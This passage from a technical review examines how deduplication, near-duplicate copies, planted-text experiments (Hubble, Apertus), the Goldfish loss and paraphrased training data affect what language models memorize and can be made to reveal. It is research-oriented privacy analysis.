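The extra half pass is probably not the whole explanation. In the C4 experiment, a full second pass raised copying by 40% in the model trained without near-duplicate documents and by 22% in the model trained without repeated strings. If deduplication had cut Pythia's copying tenfold, as it did in the C4 models, the deduplicated versions should still have copied much less, even if the extra half pass had tripled their copying. Most of the text that Pythia copies probably survived deduplication.

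### What comparing whole documents misses

Nasr and colleagues blame the coarseness of Pythia's deduplication. The developers set a threshold of 0.87 for MinHash's similarity estimate, which means two documents of equal length have to share about 93% of their word sequences to reach it. Two 1,000-word pages with 900 words in common have a similarity of about 0.82, so both normally stay in the corpus, and the 900 shared words appear twice.

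Lowering the threshold would catch more of these pairs, but it would also delete pages that contain other valuable text. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured how much repetition remains after whole-document deduplication. They split a corpus already deduplicated with MinHash into lines and counted how often each line occurred. Lines that occurred once made up 54% of the text, lines with two to four copies made up 22%, and lines with more than 20 copies made up 11%. The most frequent lines were mainly menus, licences, advertisements and copyright notices, while the less frequent ones included quotations and ordinary paragraphs. These figures somewhat overstate exact repetition, because the researchers counted lines that differed only in their numbers as identical. Many of the lines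 are also shorter than the 50 tokens that memorization tests usually require.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) tested the multilingual model TildeOpen by giving it the first halves of 965 training documents and comparing its continuations with the second halves. On average the wording was clearly different. However, for an English and a French document from FineWeb, the model reproduced boilerplate such as HTML headers verbatim and then wrote about another topic. The paper links this to the lack of deduplication across FineWeb as a whole.

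Removing repeated strings addresses the problem more directly, but it is expensive on a large corpus, so developers often split the data into portions and search each one separately. Wang and colleagues calculate what survives if copies land in N portions at random and the program deletes every copy that shares a portion with another. For a string with C copies, the expected share that survives is

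(1 − 1/N)^(C − 1).

The Olmo developers searched for duplicates in their web data in 57 separate portions. Suppose copies are spread at random across the portions, and the program removes every copy of a string that it finds more than once in the same portion. Both copies of a string that occurs twice would then remain 98% of the time, while about 17 copies of a string that occurs 100 times would remain. The real numbers depend on how a developer divides the data and whether the program keeps one copy in each portion, but the calculation shows how a thorough method can miss most strings that occur only a few times.

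Some developers may also keep extra copies on purpose, because doing so can slightly improve benchmark scores. Wang and colleagues propose counting copies across the whole corpus and keeping more of them when a passage is short and not too common. Their settings keep at least eight copies of a 200-character passage that occurs 33 times. Models trained on the resulting data averaged 52.9 on eight benchmarks, compared with 52.1 for models trained on data with a single copy of each passage.

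### Why the two results differ

A comparison between the Falcon and Pythia model families is at best weak evidence that removing repeated strings reduces copying while removing duplicate documents does not. Falcon models trained largely on RefinedWeb, whose developers removed repeated strings of more than 50 tokens. Nasr and colleagues found that Falcon's 7-billion-weight model copied 0.069% of its output and produced 101,585 distinct passages, about one-thirteenth as many as the deduplicated Pythia model of similar size. The evidence is weak because the researchers searched for Falcon's output in a collection that held only part of its training data, and because copying can differ threefold between families trained on the same corpus, as it does between GPT-Neo and Pythia.

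The C4 experiment is also evidence against such a simple rule, because removing near-duplicate documents worked almost as well there as removing strings. This is partly because C4's documents averaged fewer than 500 tokens and its builders had already removed many repeated paragraphs, so much of the remaining duplication consisted of whole pages made from templates, which comparing documents catches well. The Pile mixes web pages with books, code and academic papers, in which a short repeated passage can sit inside a long and otherwise unique document. Some of the text that deduplication removed from the Pile was probably the second or third copy of a deliberately repeated source, and the cubic relationship implies that removing those copies has far less effect than breaking up a cluster of 250,000.

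The experiments also differed in how long the models trained. Lee and colleagues trained each model for about two passes over its own version of C4, so passages that lost no copies appeared no more often in training after deduplication. The Pythia developers kept the number of training tokens the same, so passages that lost no copies appeared 1.6 times as often after deduplication as before.

Because the two experiments differ in all these ways, they cannot show how much each difference contributes. They do show that training on a "deduplicated" corpus may reduce copied output tenfold or not at all. To predict the effect, an outsider would need to know what units the developer compared, how similar they had to be to count as duplicates, whether the search covered the whole corpus, and how many passes the model made over the deduplicated text.

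## Near-copies and single appearances: what deduplication leaves behind

Deduplication by exact string matching misses copies that differ by a few tokens, and it leaves in place passages that occur only once. How much these gaps matter depends on how strongly near-copies reinforce memorization of a passage, and on how often a model memorizes text that appears only once in its training data.

### What an altered copy is worth

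Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured the effect of altered copies by planting text in training data. They used a language model to write 200 passages of 100 tokens each and picked half at random to plant. They inserted each chosen passage into a public-domain book ten times, once in its original form and nine times with some tokens replaced. They then trained an existing model for one pass on the 100 books, which totaled about 8.8 million tokens.

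The test for memorization compared the probabilities that the model gave to the planted originals and to the omitted passages. The score is the chance that this test ranks a random planted passage above a random omitted one, so 50% is no better than guessing. For GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion weights, the score was 61% after one copy and 96% after ten exact copies. It was still 92% when nine of the ten copies had 10 out of 100 tokens altered.

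The researchers converted such scores into numbers of exact copies by training more models on one to ten exact copies of each passage. In one run, the original and nine copies with 10 tokens replaced had the same effect as 6.36 exact copies. Subtracting the original leaves 5.36 for the nine altered copies, so each was worth

(6.36 − 1) / 9 = 0.60

of an exact copy. The average over five runs was 0.65, which makes nine such copies worth about 5.8 exact ones. The table gives the averages for other numbers of replaced tokens.

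| Tokens replaced out of 100 | Value of one altered copy | Value of nine, in exact copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 4.1 |
| 50 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 75 | 0.08 | 0.7 |

*Merlin* (2026), a later paper on deduplication, summarizes the result as a rate of about 0.8. That is roughly right for copies with 5% of their tokens replaced, but too high for more heavily altered ones.

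The values were similar in other models. With 10 tokens replaced, they ranged from 0.60 to 0.65 across GPT-Neo 1.3B, Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Altered copies counted for slightly more in GPT-Neo 125M than in GPT-Neo 2.7B. Changing the learning rate, which controls how much each batch changes the weights, greatly affected how much a model memorized but hardly affected the relative value of an altered copy. The relative values are therefore more likely than the raw scores to carry over to other models. However, all these models are small by current standards, and the copies were much closer together in this short extra round of training than they would be in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

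Altered copies also made passages easier to extract. Shilov and colleagues gave GPT-Neo 2.7B the first 50 tokens of each passage and scored the overlap between its continuation and the true one from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.06 after training on one copy, 0.17 when nine of the ten copies had 10 tokens replaced, and 0.31 after ten exact copies. Adding nine altered copies thus raised the score about 45% as much as adding nine exact ones. Even in the best case, the model reproduced only 5 of 100 passages exactly.

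### Shared tokens matter more than shared meaning

In the experiments above, a second language model chose replacement tokens that fitted the context. When the researchers used random tokens instead, which often destroyed the meaning, the value of a copy with 10 replacements fell from 0.65 to 0.54. A copy with 15 plausible replacements had a value of 0.52, so changing five more tokens mattered slightly more than making the ten replacements random. The curve was also much the same when the original passages were nearly incoherent.

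The model could also connect fragments of a passage separated by random tokens. A copy with one random token inserted after every 20 was worth 0.83 of an exact copy, and inserting ten at each point reduced this to 0.70. When the researchers scattered the 20-token pieces separately through the training data, the value fell to 0.48. Much of the effect therefore depended on the pieces appearing near each other.

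Ntumba (2026), in the Imperial College London press release *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, states that reworded text can contribute nearly as much to memorization as exact copies. The study does not support this for full paraphrases, which contributed between 0.13 and 0.34 times as much as an exact copy.

The privacy risk depends on which tokens change between copies. Suppose a thousand people post the same form letter, each with a different phone number. The copies reinforce the letter's wording, but each number appears only once. Shilov and colleagues found similar values when they replaced the same positions in every copy, but they scored whole passages, so a high score could come from the shared wording and would not show that the model had memorized the tokens unique to one copy. A phone number that recurs in slightly different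 email signatures is at greater risk because it is part of the shared text.

### How many near-duplicates remain

SlimPajama is a public corpus of 627 billion tokens. Its developers removed near-duplicate documents, which cut the original collection by about half. In the remaining text, Shilov and colleagues still found more than 50 million sequences of 100 tokens that occurred at least 100 times, and more than 700,000 that occurred at least 1,000 times.

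They chose 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each, searched 5% of the corpus for altered versions, and scaled the counts up to the full corpus. On average, each sequence had about 3,000 further copies within 10 token edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles about French communes that differ only in the name and a few facts. Others were software licences with small differences in formatting.

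When the researchers planted real near-duplicates from SlimPajama, each one within 10 edits had about 0.71 times the effect of an exact copy. If that value also holds for thousands of copies, 3,000 near-duplicates have the effect of about 2,100 exact copies, roughly twice that of the 1,000 exact copies. The researchers deliberately selected heavily repeated text for these counts. They did not expect a randomly chosen sequence to have many near-duplicates, so we can infer little from the counts about a typical private detail.

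Searching for repeated strings of 50 tokens would remove many of these copies, but it can miss copies with small changes. If two copies of a 100-token passage differ only at the 34th and 67th tokens, their longest shared run is 33 tokens, so both stay in the corpus. The researchers estimate that, for each selected sequence, about 2,500 near-duplicates within 20 edits would survive such a search.

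*Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), an earlier version of the study, found near-duplicates in the Pile too. Almost 30% of the Pile's repeated sequences had at least one near-duplicate with no more than four tokens changed, and about 10% had as many near-duplicates as exact copies. Grouping passages by their number of exact copies, as Carlini and colleagues did with GPT-Neo, therefore underestimates how often the model was trained on some passages or close variants of them. Near-duplicates may also partly explain why Pythia's deduplicated models still copied so much.

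TildeOpen, a multilingual model with 30 billion weights, was trained on a recent curated corpus. Its developers capped how far they upsampled each language, so that each document appeared in training at most 2.5 times on average. They also removed similar paragraphs within most languages. But in their memorization test, one of the closest matches was a long Estonian medical text that these controls had missed. *TildeOpen LLM* reports that the text appeared three times in the Estonian data, twice more in a collection of parallel translations, and again in translated versions in other languages. Comparing paragraphs only within one language cannot match a text with its translation.

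The model did not reproduce the Estonian text verbatim. Its continuation scored 47 out of 100 on a measure of shared words and short character sequences, which the developers describe as medium similarity. They did not run the same test on unseen medical texts, so some of the overlap may reflect the standard wording of medical instructions. If shared tokens drive memorization, the translations probably contributed mostly through names and numbers, though Shilov and colleagues did not test translations.

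### Passages that appear only once

In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) studied text that appeared once in training. They used deduplicated training data and two models, Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, the latter an open model with a published training order. They chose sequences from early in training that a compression program could shrink by less than 20%, which excluded most number lists and repeated phrases. At later points in training, they prompted the model with 32 tokens of each sequence and counted the edits needed to turn the model's next 64 tokens into the true continuation.

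The number of edits fluctuated with no clear trend, whereas gradual forgetting would have made it rise over time. For Pythia, this lasted from step 10,000 to step 43,000, a span of about 69 billion training tokens. Some sequences that had seemed absent came back without appearing in the data again. To test this more closely, the researchers selected sequences that needed more than 50 edits at step 10,000 but fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps.

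They suspected that the model had already stored these sequences and that further training only shifted the weights enough to reveal them. To test this, they added a little random noise to the weights of 200 copies of the step-10,000 model and kept the closest continuation. This recovered many of the sequences that later resurfaced. It did not recover sequences that the model never reproduced or had not yet encountered, so chance alone did not explain the matches. The hidden sequences also had unusually high probabilities in the unaltered model, which gives developers a simpler way to look for them.

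Generating 200 samples from the unaltered model at each of four randomness settings did not reliably recover the hidden sequences. This is weak evidence that the sequences are safe from repeated sampling. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if it has at least a 0.1% chance of appearing per attempt. A passage at that minimum would be missing from 200 samples about 82% of the time.

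Duan and colleagues give no overall rate of memorization for text seen once. The vast majority of their sequences were not memorized at either step 10,000 or step 13,000, so the experiment shows that hidden memories exist and can last, but not that they are common.

Some of the sequences may also have had near-duplicates. The published examples include an automated reply from an Ubuntu support chat and a blog disclaimer, and both look like stock text that recurs with small changes. The researchers counted a sequence as repeated only if it shared a match of at least 30 tokens with another training example. They found the same stability after excluding repeated sequences, but near-duplicates with shorter matches could remain. Some apparent memorization from a single appearance may therefore come from many similar passages.

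The planted passages provide better evidence on single appearances, because researchers wrote them for the experiment and knew exactly how often they occurred. After training on one copy, both larger GPT-Neo models produced continuations that overlapped with the true text by only 0.06 on average. Some of that overlap would probably occur by chance even for unseen passages. The conditions also favoured memorization, since the researchers tested the models right after a short training run and had chosen learning rates that made memorization easy to detect. The low overlap fits the steep effect of repetition that Kandpal and colleagues found.

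A single appearance is therefore unlikely to make a given passage extractable, at least from models of this size. But if one passage in 10,000 were extractable, a test of 100 passages would almost certainly find none. At that rate, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would contain about 10 million extractable passages of 100 tokens each. Larger models generally memorize more, so their rate could be higher.

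### Why developers do not search more strictly

Finding every near-duplicate in a large training set takes too much computation. Bore, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *FOLD*, compared every pair in a set of three million web documents, which took five days on a machine with 32 processor cores. A standard MinHash pipeline took two hours and found 92% of the near-duplicates. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of documents, so the same machine would take about 250,000 years to compare every pair among the 12.8 billion documents that the Olmo developers had left after exact deduplication.

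Even the faster methods can require too much computation. TildeOpen's developers did not search the English dataset for similar paragraphs because it was too large, and relied on its publishers' deduplication instead. Searching for altered passages inside documents is harder still. Shilov and colleagues needed 96 hours on 80 processors to look for near-duplicates of a few hundred sequences in 5% of SlimPajama.

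An option that takes less compute is to remove shorter exact matches, such as 20 tokens instead of 50. This would catch more altered copies, but 20 tokens is only about 15 words, so it would also cut quotations and standard phrases out of otherwise unique documents and leave gaps in the text. A looser definition of a duplicate has a different drawback, because near-duplicates often differ in the details that make them useful. The articles on French communes share a template, but each gives facts about a different place. Keeping only one would reduce memorization of the template but remove the facts about all the other communes.

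## Hubble and Apertus: planting text a known number of times

When a corpus contains many copies of a passage, it is hard to tell whether a model memorized the passage because of the copies or for some other reason. The most repeated texts are often licences, menus and templates, which are also easy to predict. The count can also be wrong, because most searches miss near-copies. Comparing passages with ten natural copies to passages with a thousand therefore mixes the effect of repetition with other differences in the text.

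Planting text avoids this through random assignment. Researchers collect similar passages, randomly choose how many times each one appears in the training data, and compare the results after training. Apart from the number of copies, the groups differ only by chance, so repetition must have caused any difference too large to be chance. Passages with zero copies show how well the model predicts such text without having seen it. Shilov and colleagues planted text in a short extra round of training, while two larger projects, Hubble and Apertus, planted it during pretraining.

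### How Hubble works

Wei and colleagues based the Hubble models on Meta's Llama 3 design and trained them on DCLM, a filtered and deduplicated corpus of web pages from Common Crawl. The eight main models cover every combination of two sizes (1 billion and 8 billion weights), two amounts of training text (100 billion and 500 billion tokens), and two conditions (with and without planted text).

The planted texts include 1,000-character passages from public-domain books and recent Wikipedia articles, court records, chat logs, benchmark questions and invented biographies. Each biography fills a template with details such as nationality, birth date, university and email address. The researchers randomly assigned most texts 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. To insert a copy, a program chose a training sequence, placed the text between two documents in it, and trimmed the sequence to its original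 length without cutting the planted text. The copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

Wei and colleagues removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the planted texts, since hidden copies would have made the counts wrong. To check whether mixing categories affected memorization, they also trained three extra models, each with only one category of planted text. These models memorized their texts about as well as the model that had all the categories.

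One of the planted sets, ELLie, is a language test about sentences with missing words, and many of its items share a first sentence. Some items received zero copies while similar items received up to 256. The models with planted text then answered more than half of the supposedly unseen items correctly, whereas the models without it answered almost none. The researchers concluded that they could not use ELLie to study dilution. Random assignment gives a valid comparison only if the zero-copy texts have no near-copies among the planted ones.

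### How many copies it takes

The table shows how well planted texts can be told apart from zero-copy texts by the probabilities a model assigns to them. The scoring is the same as in the experiments on altered copies, so 50% is no better than guessing. All four columns are for models trained on 500 billion tokens, and the book passages come from rarely downloaded books.

| Copies | Books, 1B model | Books, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model |
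|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 54% | 51% | 54% |
| 4 | 50% | 56% | 56% | 65% |
| 16 | 55% | 73% | 70% | 90% |
| 64 | 73% | 99.6% | 93% | 100% |
| 256 | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The larger model memorized the book passages as well after training on 16 copies as the smaller one did after 64. Depth had a weaker effect. Among models with about 1.2 billion weights, those with more layers memorized slightly more.

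The scores for a single copy are barely distinguishable from chance. The 8B model trained without the planted passages scored between 49% and 55% on the same groups of book passages. The single-copy result fits the earlier evidence that models of this size rarely memorize a passage that appears once in their training data.

Comparing probabilities detects memorization at fewer copies than extraction does. The 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens gave measurably higher probabilities to Wikipedia passages after 4 copies, but it began to complete them word for word only after 16.

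Wei and colleagues expected models to memorize popular books better, because other web pages discuss them. They compared passages from books downloaded more than 5,000 times with passages from books downloaded fewer than 100 times. The 1B model showed no noticeable difference and the 8B model only a slight one, so web pages that discuss a book seem to add little to the memorization caused by copies of its text.

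How well the models recovered details from the biographies depended heavily on the prompt. When a biography appeared 16 times in the training data, the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens supplied missing details with close to 100% accuracy if the prompt contained most of the biography, but it did much worse given only the name. The models could complete a person's random identification number when given the preceding biography, but wrote a generic statement when given only the name. Some details were also easier to recover than others, so it can be misleading to describe a whole record as memorized or not.

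### The same count in a larger corpus

The 100-billion-token and 500-billion-token training corpora contained the same planted texts, each repeated the same number of times. In nearly every test, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies when the corpus was larger. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. They conclude that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus, and recommend training on more text in addition to deduplicating it.

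Dilution also spaces the copies further apart. A text with 256 copies appeared about once every 390 million tokens in the smaller corpus and once every 2 billion in the larger one. The model trained on the larger corpus therefore had about five times as many updates on other text between copies, and more opportunity to forget.

Because the researchers assigned the texts at random, this is strong evidence that dilution reduces memorization at these sizes. It is weaker evidence for an exact rule based on relative frequency, since they compared only two corpus sizes, one five times the other. Commercial models train on far more text, but many are also much larger, which tends to increase memorization.

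Dilution also helps only if the added text does not contain more copies. If a developer doubles a corpus by adding Common Crawl snapshots, and a page with someone's phone number appears as often in the new snapshots as in the old ones, its relative frequency stays the same. Even a very low relative frequency can be enough for memorization. The 64 copies of a planted book passage together made up about one token in 35 million of the larger corpus, yet the 8B model almost always gave such passages higher probabilities than unseen ones.

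### How much a model can store per token

Limits on storage suggest another reason why larger corpora lead to less memorization. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris and colleagues estimated that models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them. Dividing this capacity by the length of training gives

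storage per token = 3.6 × number of weights / number of training tokens.

| Model | Training tokens | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 0.08 |
| Hubble 8B | 100 billion | 0.3 |
| Hubble 8B | 500 billion | 0.06 |
| Apertus 8B | 15 trillion | 0.002 |
| Apertus 70B | 15 trillion | 0.02 |

The 8B Apertus model has about one-fortieth as much storage per token as the Pythia model. During the development of Apertus, a test model with 1.5 billion weights had an average prediction error equivalent to about 2.9 bits per token, which is roughly the information needed to specify each token exactly, given such a model's predictions. At that rate, the Pythia model would need about 35 times its capacity to store its whole corpus, and the 8B Apertus model would need about 1,500 times its capacity. These figures are rough because the estimate of 3.6 bits comes from models much smaller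 than most of those in the table.

But the average doesn't limit how much of any particular passage a model can memorize, because the model need not divide its storage equally. At 2.9 bits per token, a 50-token passage takes about 150 bits, so the 8B Apertus model could hold nearly 200 million such passages if it stored nothing else. Training also favours repeated text, because each copy pushes the weights towards the same wording, and learning a passage with 10,000 copies reduces the prediction error on all of them. A larger corpus can therefore make the average passage much harder to extract while a common licence or a famous poem remains easy to extract.

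Competition with other text and forgetting between copies are plausible reasons why the larger Hubble models memorized less. They didn't run out of room, since all the planted copies together would take less than 1% of the 8B model's estimated capacity even if each needed separate storage.

### Early text and late text

To test the effect of timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more 1B models on 100 billion tokens, inserting all the copies during one half or one quarter of training. The model given the copies only in the first quarter showed no memorization of them at the end of training, while the model given them only in the last quarter memorized more than one given them evenly throughout.

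Checkpoints saved every 2,000 steps show the forgetting. Memorization of texts with 256 copies rose until about the last copy, then declined. The copies were equally concentrated in all four quarters, so concentration cannot explain why copies in the last quarter led to more memorization than copies in the first.

The researchers therefore advise developers to place sensitive text early in training. This conflicts with the common practice of saving the best sources for late, which would make those sources easier to extract. The advice is also of limited use for private details scattered across the web, because a developer who could find them could remove them. It is more useful for material developers want to keep, such as a known collection of books.

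Models may also forget early text less than they seem to, because they can keep hidden memories like those that Duan and colleagues recovered. In Pythia, memorized sequences were spread almost evenly throughout training. This may be because natural text recurs in copies and near-copies, whereas Hubble's early texts never appeared again.

### The Goldfish loss

Apertus is a pair of open models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. According to *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the developers cleaned the data by removing pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, filtering out toxic text and, in most sources, replacing email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with placeholders. They also changed how the models learned from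 the remaining text.

In ordinary pretraining, the prediction error on every token contributes to the weight updates. The Goldfish loss leaves out the error on about 2% of tokens, or roughly 0.3 trillion over all of training. The model still uses these tokens as context for later ones but is not trained to predict them.

The training program uses a hash of the 50 preceding tokens to determine whether to skip the next one. If it skips "piano" in a novel's sentence "She folded the letter and hid it in the piano", it will skip the same word in every exact copy of the novel, because the preceding text is the same. If the program chose at random each time, it would skip different words in different copies, and the model could learn the whole sentence by combining them. With the hash, a model continuing the passage has to predict "piano" from general patterns in language, and a wrong prediction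 can lead it away from the original text.

The length of the passage makes a large difference. If the program skips each token with a probability of 2%, independently of the others, the chance that it skips none of n tokens is

0.98^n.

For a 500-token passage, this is about 1 in 24,000. For a 50-token passage it is 36%, and for a ten-token phone number it is 82%. The Goldfish loss should therefore protect pages of a book much better than short private details. Even in a long passage, the model may guess some skipped tokens correctly from the context.

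### What Apertus reproduced

To measure memorization, the developers planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, during the first 12 trillion tokens of training. They included each passage between 1 and 128 times and left out another group of passages. After training, they gave the models between 50 and 5,000 tokens of each passage and compared the next 500 tokens the models generated with the original.

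Their main measure, Rouge-L, is the length of the longest common subsequence divided by the length of the original. A common subsequence is a series of tokens that appear in the same order in both texts, possibly with other tokens between them. For example, "the cat sat on the mat" and "the dog sat near the mat" share "the", "sat", "the" and "mat", which is four of six words, so the score is 0.67. Unrelated book passages score about 0.18 because common words often appear in the same order by coincidence.

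Hernández-Cano and colleagues found average scores close to this baseline for both models, regardless of the number of copies or prompt length. For the 70B model with greedy decoding and 500-token prompts, the score was 0.178 for unseen passages and 0.188 for passages with 128 copies, a difference of about five matching tokens out of 500. The longest unbroken match averaged only five to seven tokens.

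Greedy decoding often made the model repeat itself, which could have lowered the scores without reducing memorization, so the researchers repeated the test with random sampling. The output was then almost as varied as real text, but the score rose only from 0.175 to 0.180.

These results measure what the model writes in one attempt, not the probability it assigns to the original text. In Hubble, probabilities revealed memorization before exact completions did, so Rouge-L may have missed some memorization of the planted text in Apertus. The developers published the planted passages and the models, so outsiders can check this with probabilistic extraction.

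### Where near-copies undo the protection

Of the 10,672 Gutenberg passages the researchers tested, 22 scored at least 0.7. All came from famous texts, including Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays, the US Constitution and the Bible. These works also appear many times elsewhere in the training data, often with small differences in formatting.

Such differences change the hash, and even one changed token affects the next 50 positions, so the program may skip different tokens there. The planted passages had a line break about every 21 tokens, while web versions often break lines elsewhere, so the two versions may never share 50 identical tokens in a row. If they don't, the chance that the program skips a given token in both versions is 2% of 2%, or 0.04%. In a 500-token passage, that leaves an average of 0.2 tokens that the model never learns to predict, compared with about ten when the copies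 are exact.

Shilov and colleagues found that near-copies also add to memorization in ordinary training. Under the Goldfish loss, they can add even more by supplying tokens that the program skipped in other copies. Matching on normalized text, with line breaks and spacing removed, might solve the formatting problem, but it would not help with copies whose words differ.

### How much credit the Goldfish loss deserves

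The developers planted the passages a known number of times, so data cleaning does not explain the low scores. Hernández-Cano and colleagues credit the Goldfish loss. Their evidence would be stronger with a second model trained on the same 15 trillion tokens with the standard loss, but a single training run of the 70B model took about 6 million GPU hours.

The closest comparison is an earlier experiment with a similar design. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues, 2025) trained ordinary models on 83 billion tokens, 2% of them from planted book passages. Given a 50-token prompt, the 8B model reproduced the next 8,000 tokens exactly for 248 of the 500 passages it had seen 128 times. The 1B model reproduced at most 7,000 tokens, and for only one passage. None of the models reproduced 50 tokens exactly from passages with fewer than eight copies.

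This contrasts sharply with Apertus, but the passages were far more concentrated in the smaller corpus. If memorization depended only on relative frequency, 128 copies in 15 trillion tokens would have the effect of 0.7 copies in 83 billion, or about four in Hubble's larger corpus. Ordinary models memorized little or nothing at those levels, so dilution alone might have kept Apertus near the baseline. However, this calculation extrapolates the dilution result far beyond the fivefold range that Wei and colleagues tested. The Apertus models also trained on 3 trillion more tokens after the last planted passage, so any memorization had time to fade.

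The smaller experiment also made extraction easier because each planted passage filled the model's whole context window and so always began at the same position. Xu and colleagues found that recall dropped sharply when the prompt began even slightly after the start of the passage. They suggest that models rely on the first tokens in the window to retrieve what follows. In Apertus, recall of the most memorized 5% of passages did not drop this sharply and varied irregularly with the starting point. Hernández-Cano and colleagues attribute this difference to the tokens skipped by the Goldfish loss. This is some evidence that the loss affected memorization, though it does not show by how much.

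Among these most memorized passages, Apertus also reproduced more of the text planted in the first 9 trillion tokens than of the text planted in the next 3 trillion. This appears to contradict Hubble's timing result, but Apertus's comparison is less reliable because it used different texts at the two stages, and they may have differed in complexity. Hubble planted the same texts at different times. The Apertus models may also have seen fewer copies of the later passages than the developers intended. The data prepared for the later stage contained about 9.3 trillion tokens, but the 70B model trained on only 3 trillion of them. If it drew planted text at the same rate as everything else, it saw only about a third of the copies.

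Apertus 1.5 continues the training of both models and adds images and audio. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report that the developers kept the Goldfish loss with the same settings and extended it to image and audio tokens. They list no new memorization test among their evaluations, but they describe an accidental case of copying. Some captions in an image dataset still contained parts of the instructions given to the model that wrote them, and after pretraining, Apertus 1.5 occasionally reproduced those instructions. The Goldfish loss may have offered little protection here, because the same fragment can follow different text in each caption, and the hash then skips different tokens each time.

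## Training on paraphrases: wording and facts come apart

The passages planted in the training data of Apertus and Hubble's main models were repeated word for word. Rephrasing, which supplied about 6.5 trillion tokens of the data assembled for Trinity Large, repeats facts in new wording. A model trained on rephrased text may reproduce very little of the original text but still reveal the information in it.

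### How a copying test can miss a birth date

Suppose a web page has a short biography of Ilse Varga, a fictional translator born on 9 March 1974, and a developer trains a model on 64 rewordings of it. One version opens with her birth date, another with her home town, and a third puts the date in brackets. The longest string that any two versions share is about a dozen tokens.

A tester now runs the standard extraction test on the original biography. Say that 10 of the 50 tokens to be reproduced carry facts, and the model gives each of them a probability of 95%. The other 40 could be worded in many ways, so the model gives the original choice a typical probability of 60%. The probability of the exact continuation is then

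0.95^10 × 0.6^40 ≈ 8 × 10^−10,

or about one success in 1.2 billion attempts. By this test, the biography is not extractable. But if someone asks when Ilse Varga was born, the model only has to produce the date. If the date takes five tokens with a probability of 95% each, the model answers correctly 0.95^5, or about 77%, of the time.

### Reworded biographies in Hubble

Wei and colleagues tested this case in pretraining by training two more models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens. They planted the same texts as in the main models' training data, but replaced each copy of the invented biographies and one set of test questions with a different paraphrase written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. A biography that had appeared 64 times word for word now appeared in 64 different wordings. A program rejected any biography paraphrase that left out one of the person's details.

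The effect on privacy depended on how much the attacker already knew. In the easiest test, only one detail was missing, and the model chose it from 10 candidates, or 15 for email addresses. The 8B model was right 100% of the time when trained on exact copies and 89% of the time when trained on paraphrases. Random guessing would succeed at most 10% of the time, so paraphrasing reduced the success of this attack only slightly.

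When the prompt contained only the person's name, the order reversed for biographies with many repetitions. The 8B model trained on paraphrases produced personal details more accurately than the one trained on exact copies. This result is more worrying because the attack is more realistic. The reversal did not hold in every test, and the 1B model trained on paraphrases could not generate the details at all. The researchers also trained only one paraphrase model of each size, so the 8B model's margin is uncertain.

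Wei and colleagues suggest that a model remembers meaning better after training on paraphrases, and wording better after training on exact copies. When every copy is identical, the same words always come before a person's birth date, so the model can predict the date by continuing a familiar string. When the wording varies, the person's name is the most reliable clue to the date.

Results from the models trained on exact copies fit this explanation. When the prompt gave only a name and nationality, most details were harder to recover the later they came in the original biography. For later details, such a prompt leaves out more of the text that normally comes before them.

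### Why reworded test questions did not transfer

The paraphrased test questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions with four options each. After training on paraphrases of these questions, both models answered the originals no better than chance. Wei and colleagues suspect that a handful of test examples is too few for a model to learn the task, so it only memorizes them.

The form of the answers may also matter. Every version of a biography attaches the details to the same name, whereas the answer to an MMLU question is a letter that means nothing without the question and its list of options.

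The models may also have been too weak to use what they had stored. The 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens without planted text scored 28% on MMLU, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The same design trained on 500 billion tokens scored 54%. A model that scores near chance may answer wrongly even when it has learned the relevant fact, so the result is weak evidence that a more capable model would gain nothing from paraphrased test questions.

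### Storing a fact and being able to retrieve it

Researchers have used finetuning, a short extra round of training on a small dataset, to study more closely how memorizing a text's wording differs from learning its facts. The models are usually trained on the new text shortly before the test, often several times, so these experiments are better evidence about how this difference arises than about how often it appears after pretraining.

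Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated storage from retrieval in two stages. They first finetuned one copy of a small Pythia model on facts written as statements, such as "The capital of A is B", and a second copy on the same facts written in five forms, including questions and dialogue. They then trained both copies on new facts, all written as statements.

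Both copies could complete the new statements almost perfectly. But the statement-only model almost never gave the capital when prompted with a list entry such as "- Capital of X:", a form that neither had trained on, while the other model gave it 97.7% of the time. In a version with five kinds of facts, the statement-only model gave the right birth year for 34% of list entries and the other model for 98%. Since both had learned the statements equally well, they differed in how well they could retrieve the facts. This skill also carried over between facts, since a model whose earlier training used key-value entries with the wrong capitals still gave the right answer for 64% of the new facts in list form.

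Hubble's chat logs show a similar gap between storage and retrieval after pretraining. The 8B model memorized planted conversations, but when given a username, it barely beat chance at picking that user's personality description from ten candidates. When given the description instead, it picked the right username up to 34% of the time for chats with 64 copies.

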